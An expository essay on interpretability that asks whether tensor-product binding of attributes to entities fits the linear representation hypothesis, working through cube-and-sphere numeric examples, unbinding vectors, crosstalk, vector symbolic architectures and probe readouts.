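# Is multilinear binding compatible with the linear representation hypothesis?

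## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim, and why is binding a problem for it?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, an artificial neural network represents a concept, such as "this text is in French" or "this object is red", as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and it represents several concepts at once by adding their directions. Much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, starts from this hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 16 papers that used the term up to 2023 and 612 by December 2025.

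The idea behind the linear representation hypothesis predates its name. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found consistent relationships between the vectors a language model assigns to words. For example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". Researchers have disputed the extent of these regularities ever since. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early test of these analogies but below 30% on a larger one, according to Lee and colleagues.

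Binding means recording which attribute belongs to which entity, not just which attributes and entities are present. A plain sum of attribute and entity directions cannot do this, because the sum is the same however they are paired. Whether this counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on which of several claims one means by it.

### Vectors, probes, ablation and steering

At each layer, a language model has a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), called an activation vector. In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, the term usually refers to the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. An activation vector with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector whose length we ignore, and the dot product of an activation vector with a direction measures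 how much of that direction the activation vector contains.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries plus a constant. Researchers train it on many examples. If it does well on new ones, the activations contain the information in a form that a linear function can extract, but the network may not use it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates forming a representation with using it.

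Ablation and steering test whether a network uses a direction. To ablate a direction *u* of length 1, one replaces each activation vector *h* with *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*, which removes the component of *h* along *u*, and checks what the network can no longer do. One can ablate a subspace spanned by several directions in the same way. To steer, one adds a multiple of some vector to *h* and checks how the output changes. This vector is often the average activation on prompts that show a concept minus the average on prompts that don't. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated this way from limited data may also include other factors that happened to vary with the concept.

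*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why one vector need not serve for all of these methods. If an invertible matrix *A* changes the coordinates of the activation space, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, but a probe's weights *w* must become *A*⁻ᵀ*w* to give the same readings. Steering vectors and probe weights are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are lists of *d* numbers, and the best vector for reading a concept need not be the best one for writing it. A vector's length also matters for steering but not for ablation. In their work on how language models refuse requests, Andy Arditi and colleagues steered by adding a "refusal" vector at its full length, but ablated by rescaling the vector and removing the activations' entire component along it. Both interventions worked, but they support slightly different claims.

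### Four claims under one name

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the statement that most later work starts from. Features, by which they mean roughly the interpretable properties of an input, correspond to directions *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on, and an activation vector is a weighted sum:

*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

where *x*₁ is how strongly the first feature is active. There are already two claims in this, that a concept is one direction and that concepts combine by addition. People also use the name for the claim that a linear probe can read a concept out, and for the claim that adding a concept's vector changes the network's behaviour in that respect and no other.

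The claims overlap but are not equivalent. If activations are sums, then swapping one term for another always produces the same displacement, whatever the other terms are. But this doesn't guarantee that each feature can be read cleanly, because a network may store more features than it has dimensions (superposition), and their directions then interfere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that features are stored linearly from the claim that they are linearly accessible, and proves a gap between what linear and non-linear decoding can achieve.

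*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the most exact version of "one concept, one direction". A concept here is anything one can change in isolation, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes. The concept has a linear representation if the difference between the two vectors points the same way in every pair of words that differ only in that concept. For sex, such pairs include man and woman, king and queen, and *roi* and *reine*, so vector(queen) − vector(king) and vector(woman) − vector(man) must be positive multiples of the same vector, though their lengths may differ.

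Park and colleagues state the condition once for the space containing a vector for each word a language model can output, and again for the space containing the model's activation vector for the text so far. In the second space, a suitable pair of texts would be "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", because switching between them shifts the odds of the target concept without affecting any concept that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues use the condition on output words to prove that a linear function of the activation vector gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king". They use the condition on texts to prove that adding the concept's vector makes the target value more probable and leaves independent concepts unchanged. With the right choice of inner product, the rule for measuring angles and lengths, the same vector can be used both to read the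 concept and to change it.

Lee and colleagues stress that this result holds only for the last layer, because the proofs rely on the step that turns the final activation vector into word probabilities. Most experiments find that probes and steering work best in the middle of the network. The condition can still define a linear concept there, but researchers have to test separately whether the theorems' conclusions about probes and steering hold.

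The claim that each feature is a single direction also has counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which need two dimensions and so can't be represented by a single direction. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions like "four months from January", and interventions on its activations showed that it uses a circle to answer them.

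Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had mixed up two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah now used "linear representation" to mean only the second, and gave two criteria for it. Composition as addition requires that the vector for two features together be the sum of their separate vectors. Intensity as scaling requires that a stronger instance of a feature be the same vector multiplied by a larger number. Weekdays arranged in a circle can meet both criteria if each day has its own ray from zero, with distance along the ray giving the strength. In Olah's view, the field could give up one-dimensional features without losing much, but if representations were not mathematically linear it would be "back to the drawing board". *From Data Statistics to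 Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a possible exception, directions that code a numerical value such as a cosine. Doubling such a vector gives a different cosine, perhaps an impossible one, rather than a stronger instance of the same cosine.

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many concepts they cover. In the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguished a weak form, in which some features are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative. The circles count against the strong form if "direction" means one dimension. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak form, since any counterexample can be treated as a feature the word "some" never included. They want each claim to name the model, the layer, the data and the feature.

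Whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. When Neel Nanda and colleagues tested a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at telling whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's. For binding, the candidate features are "red", "the cube is red" and "something is red", and a model might represent some of them linearly but not others.

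### One sum, two scenes

Suppose a network has to represent a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere in a single activation vector, and that it has one vector for each of the four concepts. Addition gives

cube + red + sphere + blue.

Now swap the colours. The scene with a blue cube and a red sphere gives

cube + blue + sphere + red,

which is the same vector. Nothing later in the network can separate the scenes on the basis of it, and neither can a probe, however elaborate, because the inputs are identical. The trouble is therefore worse than a failure of linear reading. The information is gone.

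Neuroscientists and connectionists have long known about this problem. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with a red apple and a green pear, and traces a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. The problem also arises for relations and order. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) points out that the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector doesn't specify which animal is sitting on which. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) makes the same point about order, since a sum of vectors for the numbers 2, 1 and 7 fits the sequence 2, 7, 1 just as well. A language model can keep the cube at one token and the sphere at another, but the problem remains wherever one vector has to represent the whole scene.

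The obvious fix is to give every pair of shape and colour its own vector. Let *v*(cube, red) mean that the cube is red, where this vector need not be the sum of the cube vector and the red vector. The first scene is then *v*(cube, red) + *v*(sphere, blue), and the second is *v*(cube, blue) + *v*(sphere, red). The activation is still a sum of directions, but each direction now represents a pair. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses the extreme case, with one neuron for each combination of shape and colour, and notes that such a code can represent an arbitrary set of objects, such as a red circle and a blue square.

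Separate names for the pairs are not enough, however. The two sums differ only if

*v*(cube, red) − *v*(cube, blue) ≠ *v*(sphere, red) − *v*(sphere, blue).

The left side is the displacement from repainting the cube from blue to red, and the right side is the displacement from repainting the sphere in the same way. If they are equal, the two scenes again have the same representation. A code that binds colours to objects in this way must therefore change by a different displacement depending on which object is repainted. This conflicts with the hypothesis, because if the direction for "red rather than blue" were the same for every object, the code could not distinguish which object was red.

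Park and colleagues require only that displacements be parallel, so they can differ in length. A network could therefore distinguish the two scenes by doubling the colour vector for the cube but not for the sphere, and "red" would still have a single direction. But a vector's length is supposed to represent a feature's intensity, and here it would also indicate which object has the colour. If the colours vary in intensity, the ambiguity returns, because a half-strength red cube beside a full-strength blue sphere gives the same sum as a half-strength blue cube beside a full-strength red sphere.

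Pair vectors avoid this, but with *n* entities and *m* colours the network needs *n* × *m* of them, where separate concepts would need only *n* + *m* vectors. For a thousand entities and a hundred colours, that is 100,000 vectors instead of 1,100. The Othello model is a small real example. Its board has 64 squares, each of which is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained linear probes on this model in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. The probes amount to 192 directions, one for each state of each square, whereas separate vectors for the 64 squares and 3 states would number 67. Language would need a separate concept for every word in every grammatical position, a number Zhang and McCoy call "hopelessly large".

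Addition seems to need very few dimensions by comparison. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that an additive code for *k* concepts with *n* values each needs at least 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) dimensions, and that this many can be enough. Ten attributes with ten values each would fit into 91 dimensions and cover ten billion combinations, as long as there is only one object to describe.

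Giving each pair its own vector is probably a bigger problem for learning than for storage. Superposition lets a network store far more directions than it has dimensions, provided that few are active at once, and most pairs are absent from most scenes. But if the pair vectors are unrelated, what the network has learned about red cubes doesn't help it with red spheres, and a pair that never appeared in training has no vector. Researchers may also struggle to find the vectors for rare pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each half may be common enough for an automatic search to find but the combination may be too rare.

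A network could avoid most of this problem by building its pair vectors according to a rule. In a tensor-product code, it would multiply a vector for the entity by a vector for the colour, so that *n* + *m* vectors generate all *n* × *m* pairs. The result is linear in either vector when the other is held fixed. Researchers could disagree about whether that is enough for the linear representation hypothesis. One view is that linearity still holds within each role, meaning the place that an attribute fills, which here is the cube or the sphere. Red has one direction for the cube and another for the sphere, and the scene is still the sum of its pair vectors. The opposing view is that red no longer has a single direction, and that allowing a separate direction for each pair removes most of what made the hypothesis worth stating.

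## How does a tensor product bind an attribute to an entity, and where is it linear?

In the late 1980s, Paul Smolensky worked out how a network could build its pair vectors by multiplication. He began the work as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that the way neural networks represent information makes them inadequate models of the mind. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) treats any structure as a set of roles, each occupied by a filler. In the string *aba*, the roles are the first, second and third positions, and the fillers are letters. In the scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, the roles are the two objects and the fillers are their colours.

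Every role has a vector *r* and every filler has a vector *f*. To bind them, one takes their outer product *r* ⊗ *f*, which is a table of every entry of *r* times every entry of *f*. If *r* has *p* entries and *f* has *q*, the table is a matrix with *p* rows and *q* columns, and the number in row *s* and column *t* is *r*ₛ*f*ₜ. The code for the whole scene is the sum of these matrices over its roles:

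*B* = Σᵢ *r*ᵢ ⊗ *f*ᵧ₍ᵢ₎

where *y*(*i*) is the filler of role *i*. Listing the entries of *B* one after another gives an ordinary activation vector with *pq* numbers. "Tensor product" is the general name for the operation, which also works with three or more vectors.

The outer product is bilinear, meaning linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. For any numbers *a* and *b*,

(*ar* + *br*′) ⊗ *f* = *a*(*r* ⊗ *f*) + *b*(*r*′ ⊗ *f*)

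*r* ⊗ (*af* + *bf*′) = *a*(*r* ⊗ *f*) + *b*(*r* ⊗ *f*′)

The first line holds because (*ar*ₛ + *br*′ₛ)*f*ₜ = *ar*ₛ*f*ₜ + *br*′ₛ*f*ₜ in every entry, and the second holds for the same reason.

The tensor product is not linear in the two vectors jointly. Doubling both inputs of a linear map doubles the output, but (2*r*) ⊗ (2*f*) = 4(*r* ⊗ *f*). Expanding (*r*_cube + *r*_sphere) ⊗ (red + blue) gives all four pairs, including the blue cube and the red sphere, so a network that adds first and multiplies afterwards loses the binding. To preserve it, the network has to multiply each role by its own filler and then add the products.

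After each role vector is multiplied by its filler vector, the products are added. Let *x*ᵢₖ be 1 if role *i* has filler *k* and 0 otherwise. Then *B* is the sum of *x*ᵢₖ(*r*ᵢ ⊗ *f*ₖ) over all pairs. This is the weighted sum of the linear representation hypothesis, with role-filler pairs as the features. Repainting the cube from blue to red changes *B* by *r*_cube ⊗ (red − blue), and repainting the sphere changes it by *r*_sphere ⊗ (red − blue). These changes differ as long as the two role vectors differ, as a binding code requires. If all roles share one vector, the code is again a plain sum of fillers.

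Unlike a set of unrelated pair vectors, these vectors also carry similarities over from their parts. The dot product of two pairs is the product of the dot products of their roles and their fillers:

(*r* ⊗ *f*)·(*r*′ ⊗ *f*′) = (*r*·*r*′)(*f*·*f*′)

If the cube and the sphere have similar role vectors, a red cube and a red sphere have similar codes, so what a network learns about one can help with the other.

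The definition covers some simple codes. If each role vector has a single 1, in a different position for each role, and zeros elsewhere, each role gets its own row of the matrix, and the code stores the fillers side by side in separate blocks of neurons. If the filler vectors also have this form, each role-filler pair has its own neuron. Smolensky found that most earlier networks for structured data used one of these two special cases. For example, NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English, had a separate pool of input units for each of seven letter positions.

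### The cube and the sphere in numbers

Take these vectors, all of length 1:

- *r*_cube = (1, 0) and *r*_sphere = (0.6, 0.8)
- red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1)

The colours are at right angles, but the roles overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. The two scenes are

```
red cube        blue sphere       first scene
[ 1   0 ]   +   [ 0   0.6 ]   =   [ 1   0.6 ]
[ 0   0 ]       [ 0   0.8 ]       [ 0   0.8 ]

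blue cube       red sphere        second scene
[ 0   1 ]   +   [ 0.6   0 ]   =   [ 0.6   1 ]
[ 0   0 ]       [ 0.8   0 ]       [ 0.8   0 ]
```

The two matrices differ, so the code keeps the binding.

To find the colour of one object, one needs an unbinding vector. This is a vector *u*ᵢ whose dot product is 1 with role *i* and 0 with every other role. Multiplying the matrix by it from the left gives

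*u*ᵢᵀ*B* = Σⱼ (*u*ᵢ·*r*ⱼ) *f*ᵧ₍ⱼ₎ = *f*ᵧ₍ᵢ₎

because every term except the one for role *i* vanishes. The recovery is exact, and it is linear in *B*.

Unbinding vectors exist for all the roles exactly when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If *R* is the matrix with these independent role vectors as columns, there is a matrix *U* with *U*ᵀ*R* = *I*, and the columns of *U* are the unbinding vectors. If some role vector is a weighted sum of the others, any *u* whose dot product with each of the others is 0 also has dot product 0 with that one, not the 1 that unbinding requires.

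In the example, the cube's unbinding vector must have the form (1, *a*) to give 1 with (1, 0). It must also satisfy 0.6 + 0.8*a* = 0, so it is (1, −0.75). The same reasoning gives (0, 1.25) for the sphere. Reading out the first scene:

- cube: 1 × (1, 0.6) − 0.75 × (0, 0.8) = (1, 0), which is red
- sphere: 1.25 × (0, 0.8) = (0, 1), which is blue

And the second:

- cube: 1 × (0.6, 1) − 0.75 × (0.8, 0) = (0, 1), which is blue
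- sphere: 1.25 × (0.8, 0) = (1, 0), which is red

Overlap between the roles amplifies noise. Both unbinding vectors have length 1.25, so if every entry of the matrix contains independent noise of the same size, the noise in the recovered colour is 1.25 times as large. For two role vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the factor is 1/sin θ, which is about 7 when their dot product is 0.99. A noisy network could therefore hardly use the recovery when roles are this close, even though they are linearly independent and the recovery would be exact without noise.

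Reading out with the role vector itself, which has length 1, avoids the amplification. But Smolensky proved that the readout then also includes the other fillers, each in proportion to the overlap between its role and the one being read. This contamination is called crosstalk. For the cube in the first scene, the readout is (1, 0.6), which is red plus 0.6 of blue. Red is still the larger component, but a second blue object with the same overlap would raise blue to 1.2, and the cube would be read as blue.

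Zhang and McCoy compromise between the two methods by computing unbinding vectors with a regularised inverse, (*R*ᵀ*R* + λ*I*)⁻¹*R*ᵀ. This gives the exact vectors at λ = 0 and approaches multiples of the role vectors as λ grows. They use λ = 0.1 because the role vectors they estimate from trained networks are noisy. For the cube in the first scene, this setting would give (0.87, 0.07), with a noise factor of 1.04.

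The guarantee of exact recovery also assumes one filler per role. If "cube" is a role and the scene contains a red cube and a blue cube, the readout is red + blue, which doesn't assign each color to a particular cube. In a similar example from Smolensky, the roles are first and second position, and the letter pairs *ab* and *cd* stored together have the same representation as *ad* and *cb*. The pairs stay distinct if each first letter's role is instead "followed by *b*" or "followed by *d*". Whether a tensor product solves a binding problem therefore depends on the choice of roles as well as on the multiplication.

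A code can have more roles than the role vectors have dimensions, because Smolensky's proof requires linear independence only among the roles used in a particular scene. But then the unbinding vectors change from scene to scene. If any two roles can appear together, a fixed readout, such as a trained probe, can be exact only if all the roles are linearly independent.

Approximate readout is less demanding. Smolensky showed that the expected overlap between two random role vectors in *N* dimensions shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. With 1,000 dimensions, the overlap is about 0.025, and by Smolensky's formula a scene can hold about 40 bindings before the expected intrusions from other fillers add up to the size of the correct filler. This estimate is pessimistic because intrusions can be positive or negative and so partly cancel.

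### Compressed bindings

With the full tensor product, binding two vectors of 100 numbers each produces 10,000 numbers, and binding the result to a third such vector produces a million. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* calls the full tensor product "thoroughly impractical" for this reason, and describes a family of methods that apply a function to reduce the *n*² entries of the outer product to *n* numbers. One fact about bilinear maps applies to all of these methods, though they look quite different.

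Suppose β(*r*, *f*) is any way of combining a role and a filler into a new vector that is linear in each separately. Write *r* and *f* in coordinates, with *e*ₛ for the vector that has a 1 in place *s* and zeros elsewhere. Linearity in each argument then gives

β(*r*, *f*) = Σₛₜ *r*ₛ*f*ₜ β(*e*ₛ, *e*ₜ)

The vectors β(*e*ₛ, *e*ₜ) are fixed, and the weights *r*ₛ*f*ₜ are the entries of the outer product. So every bilinear map is a linear map applied to the tensor product. We can compute it by first forming all the products and then taking fixed weighted sums of them.

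Elementwise multiplication, for instance, keeps only the diagonal of the outer product. Circular convolution, the method of Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, adds up the entries along diagonals that wrap around the edges. For vectors of length 2, its first output is *r*₁*f*₁ + *r*₂*f*₂ and its second is *r*₁*f*₂ + *r*₂*f*₁. The four pairs in the example become:

| Pair | Full product, row by row | Elementwise product | Circular convolution |
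|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| blue cube | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| red sphere | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| blue sphere | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The elementwise product maps the blue cube to zero and gives the red sphere a scaled-down copy of the red cube's code. Circular convolution distinguishes the two scenes, as (1.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.8), but gives a red sphere the same code as a cube that is 0.6 red and 0.8 blue. Four pairs can't be linearly independent in two dimensions, so any compression this severe makes some of them overlap, which causes crosstalk in a linear readout even if the original roles were independent.

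A compression can also bring the binding problem back in full. The difference between the matrices for the two scenes is (*r*_cube − *r*_sphere) ⊗ (red − blue), and any linear map that sends this difference to zero makes the scenes identical. For example, adding twice the top row to the bottom row turns both scenes into (2, 2).

Tiny vectors like these are easy to follow, but they make the methods look less accurate than they are with the long random vectors they were designed for. Plate assumes that the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/*n*. A second operation, circular correlation, then recovers a noisy version of the filler, and the variance of the noise in each entry falls as *n* grows. The recovered vector only has to be close enough to the original for the network to recognise it. A separate memory of clean vectors can then supply the original. In Plate's example,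 three pairs drawn from 1,024 items contain slightly less than 60 bits of information, which a vector with 512 entries stores easily.

Much of the crosstalk can come from the decoder rather than the code. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) compared two ways of recovering features from a sum of random vectors. Taking the dot product with each feature's vector gave noisy estimates, while searching for a sparse set of features that together explain the whole vector was almost perfectly accurate. However, the sparse search failed abruptly once its mathematical conditions no longer held, whereas the dot products got worse gradually. The paper also showed that the elementwise product of two such vectors is a compressed copy of the outer product of the sparse lists of features behind them. So a compressed vector may still contain a binding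 that is hard to read linearly.

In a transformer, the natural way to compress a tensor product is an arbitrary linear map into the residual stream, which Wattenberg and Viégas write as a projection π(*xy*ᵀ) from *n* × *n* numbers to *n*. If *x* and *y* are each built from *m* feature vectors, then by linearity the result is a weighted sum of *m*² possible pair vectors. A map of this kind mattered in practice when McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) fitted tensor-product codes to trained networks in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*.

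Such a map loses no information if the pairs that actually occur remain linearly independent. Zhang and McCoy fitted products with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries to networks with only 256 hidden units, and could often recover the products from the activations. They had no principled explanation but suggested that the products might not fill the 4,096-dimensional space. The products cannot fill it, because the inputs were lists of six numbers from a vocabulary of 20, which gives only 6 × 20 = 120 pairs, so the products span at most 120 dimensions.

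In another test, the product and the network both had 400 dimensions, so the map between them was invertible in principle. Its inverse recovered the products from Zhang and McCoy's approximation of the activations but failed on the network's real activations, even though the approximation and the real activations were closely correlated. The map shrank many directions almost to nothing, and an exact inverse has to stretch these back, along with any error in them. This is the same problem as the 1.25 in the cube example, on a larger scale. A regularised inverse limits the stretching.

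The methods in this family are called vector symbolic architectures. *Hey Pentti, We Did It! (2025)* defines one as a vector space with a bilinear product that has an approximate inverse, among other conditions. According to McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, all the major ones are special cases of *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*, a tensor-product code followed by a linear map and a constant shift, given suitable role and filler vectors. These include binary codes that bind by the "exclusive or" of two bits, because this operation is ordinary multiplication when the bits are written as 1 and −1. Because the form is so broad, a good fit doesn't show which member of the family a network uses, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues acknowledge.

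### A matrix for each role

There is another way to bind that involves no role vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas represent an ordered pair (*x*, *y*) by *Ax* + *By*, where *A* and *B* are two fixed matrices. For the scene with the red cube and blue sphere, this would be

*h* = *M*_cube red + *M*_sphere blue

If the matrices are random rotations, the vectors for "red" in the two roles will be nearly at right angles, so a dot product can recover each one with little interference. A search for features would then find several vectors for the same colour, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Frady and colleagues describe a simple version that marks positions in a list by shuffling the entries of each item's vector with a fixed permutation. The first item's vector is left unchanged, the second's is shuffled once, the third's twice, and so on.

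This kind of binding also seems easier for a standard network to implement. Smolensky built the outer product from units that multiply two incoming activities, and most networks don't have such units. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that passing vectors through different matrices and adding the results resembles what a transformer's attention layers already do.

Binding with matrices is linear in the filler, but there is no role vector for it to be linear in. In a bilinear code, by contrast, the matrix itself must depend linearly on the role vector:

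*M*(*r*) = *r*₁*M*₁ + *r*₂*M*₂ + …

with one fixed matrix for each entry of *r*. A role vector halfway between the cube's and the sphere's must get a matrix halfway between theirs. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures (2020)* describes a method that meets this condition, because it makes the matrix by rearranging the entries of one vector into a square. Another method computes a number from one vector with a hash function, and shifts the entries of the other vector by that many places. For a given first vector the shift is linear in the second, but averaging two first vectors doesn't average their shifts, so the method is not bilinear in the vectors as given.

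For a fixed set of roles, however, the distinction can disappear. Suppose the role vectors are linearly independent and each role has its own matrix *M*ᵢ, chosen in any way at all. Define

*M*(*r*) = Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ·*r*) *M*ᵢ

using the unbinding vectors. This is linear in *r*, and for role *j* it gives exactly *M*ⱼ, because *u*ᵢ·*r*ⱼ is 1 when *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. So *M*(*r*)*f* is bilinear and agrees with the original code on every role and every filler. If nothing else determines the role vectors, one can always choose independent ones, such as a single 1 in a different place for each role. Any code with a matrix for each role then counts as a linear map applied to a tensor product. Even the method with the hash function does, once one replaces its original role vectors with independent ones.

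The two kinds of binding differ when there are more roles than role dimensions. Suppose we add a cone to the example, with role vector (0, 1). This vector equals 1.25 *r*_sphere − 0.75 *r*_cube, so a bilinear code must give the cone the matrix 1.25 *M*_sphere − 0.75 *M*_cube. We can then calculate the vector for "the cone is red" from those for "the cube is red" and "the sphere is red", without an example of a red cone. With free matrices, the cone's matrix could be anything. The bilinear code also has crosstalk, because three roles in two dimensions can't be linearly independent. The cube's old unbinding vector, (1, −0.75), now returns the cube's colour vector plus −0.75 times the cone's.

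For a thousand entities with 50-dimensional role vectors, a bilinear code needs 50 basic matrices and a short vector for each entity, while a code with a free matrix for each entity needs a thousand matrices. Free matrices could also arrange the colours differently for every entity, such as by placing red close to orange for cubes and far from it for spheres. The bilinear code is therefore the stronger claim, but only if the role vectors have few dimensions or are determined by something outside the fit, such as the vectors a network already uses for the entities themselves. When a researcher fits an independent vector to each of a handful of roles, a good fit shows that the code is linear in the filler for each role but can't show that it is linear in the role.

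## Which statements have a direction: "the cube is red", "red", or "something is red"?

In a tensor-product code, only some of these statements have a direction, and which ones do depends on what "having a direction" means. It can mean that making the statement true always moves the activation vector in the same direction, whatever else is in the scene. It can also mean that we can tell whether the statement is true by applying one fixed list of weights, called a readout, to the activation vector.

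The derivations use only the cube and the sphere. Their role vectors are *r*_cube = (1, 0) and *r*_sphere = (0.6, 0.8), with unbinding vectors *u*_cube = (1, −0.75) and *u*_sphere = (0, 1.25). The colours are red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1). We also need the equivalent of an unbinding vector for red, a readout red\* that has dot product 1 with red and 0 with every other colour. Here red\* = (1, 0).

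### "The cube is red"

"The cube is red" can have a direction in this code, even though binding is multiplication. Multiplication isn't linear when both factors vary, but here one factor, the cube's role vector, is the same in every scene, and multiplying by a constant is linear.

The pair direction is *r*_cube ⊗ red. Repainting the cube from blue to red adds *r*_cube ⊗ (red − blue), which is

```
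[ 1  -1 ]
[ 0   0 ]
```

whether the sphere is red, blue or missing. So the statement passes the test about change.

It also has a readout. To find out whether the cube is red, we unbind the cube and then apply red\* to the result, which gives *u*_cubeᵀ*B* red\*. Both vectors are known in advance, so we can multiply them once and keep the product *u*_cube ⊗ red\* as a single list of weights:

```
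[  1     0 ]
[ -0.75  0 ]
```

Multiplying these weights by the entries of the first scene and summing gives 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1. In the second scene, where the cube is blue, the sum is 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 is therefore always right. The same construction works for any role and filler, as long as the role vectors are linearly independent and the filler vectors are too.

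The readout differs from the pair direction. If we use the pair direction as weights, we get 1 for the first scene and 0.6 for the second, because of crosstalk from the sphere. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning readouts into directions works in every coordinate system without extra structure such as an inner product.

The probe that Lee and colleagues trained on the Othello model is a real example. It maps the activation vector linearly to a matrix *B*, then scores each square and colour by *r*ᵀ*Bf*, where *r* is a learned vector for the square and *f* is one for the colour. The score is bilinear in *r* and *f*, but once training has fixed them, it is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, so the probe can be multiplied out into 192 linear probes. These pointed in nearly the same directions as linear probes trained separately. That isn't surprising when the square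 vectors have 64 dimensions, since the factored probe then has enough dimensions to copy the linear ones, but the similarity was still high with 56, which is too few. Lee and colleagues claim only that the network's linear directions can be factored in this way, not that the network itself multiplies squares by colours.

Zhang and McCoy took a similar approach with lists and sentences. They built a linear probe for each position from a single tensor-product fit, using the same filler vectors each time and changing the unbinding vector. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones, including at positions where the trained ones did badly.

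### "Red"

The length of *r* ⊗ *f* is the length of *r* times the length of *f*. Dividing the dot product of two pairs by their lengths therefore gives a product rule for cosines:

cos(*r* ⊗ *f*, *r*′ ⊗ *f*′) = cos(*r*, *r*′) × cos(*f*, *f*′)

If both fillers are red, the second factor is 1, so the cosine depends only on the roles. The directions for "the cube is red" and "the sphere is red" have a cosine of 0.6, the same as the cosine between the cube and sphere roles. If the two roles were at right angles, the cosine would be 0, and the direction for "the cube is red" would be no closer to the one for "the sphere is red" than to the one for "the cube is blue". You then couldn't tell from the angle between the first two directions that both statements are about red.

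The two directions are parallel only if the role vectors are. Suppose *r*_cube ⊗ red = *c*(*r*_sphere ⊗ red) for some number *c*. Red has a nonzero entry, and dividing the column for that entry on both sides by the entry gives *r*_cube = *c r*_sphere.

This argument uses no angles or lengths, so it still holds if a network stores the product in other coordinates. Yao and colleagues point out that an invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel but can change the cosine between vectors that aren't. For example, replacing *B* with a matrix whose rows are the colours recovered with *u*_cube and *u*_sphere is an invertible change of coordinates that turns the role vectors into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between the red cube and the red sphere drops from 0.6 to 0, though the code contains the same information. So a researcher who finds a cosine of 0.6 between two "red" directions in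 a real network can't conclude that the roles overlap by 0.6.

A map that loses information can make the directions parallel. If the map sends (*r*_cube − *c r*_sphere) ⊗ (red − blue) to zero, repainting the cube has *c* times the effect of repainting the sphere. At best, the code can then bind colours to objects only by length, which fails when the colours vary in intensity.

Park and colleagues require that changing only the concept always moves the activation vector in the same direction. We can now apply this condition to scenes instead of texts.

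For the concept "colour of the cube", going from blue to red, the pairs are scenes that differ only in the cube's colour. The difference is *r*_cube ⊗ (red − blue) for every pair, so the condition holds, and the differences also have the same length. The cube's colour can vary independently of the sphere's, since all four combinations are possible.

For the concept "colour", the pairs include repainting the cube and repainting the sphere:

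```
repainting the cube     repainting the sphere
[ 1  -1 ]               [ 0.6  -0.6 ]
[ 0   0 ]               [ 0.8  -0.8 ]
```

Neither matrix is a multiple of the other, so the condition fails.

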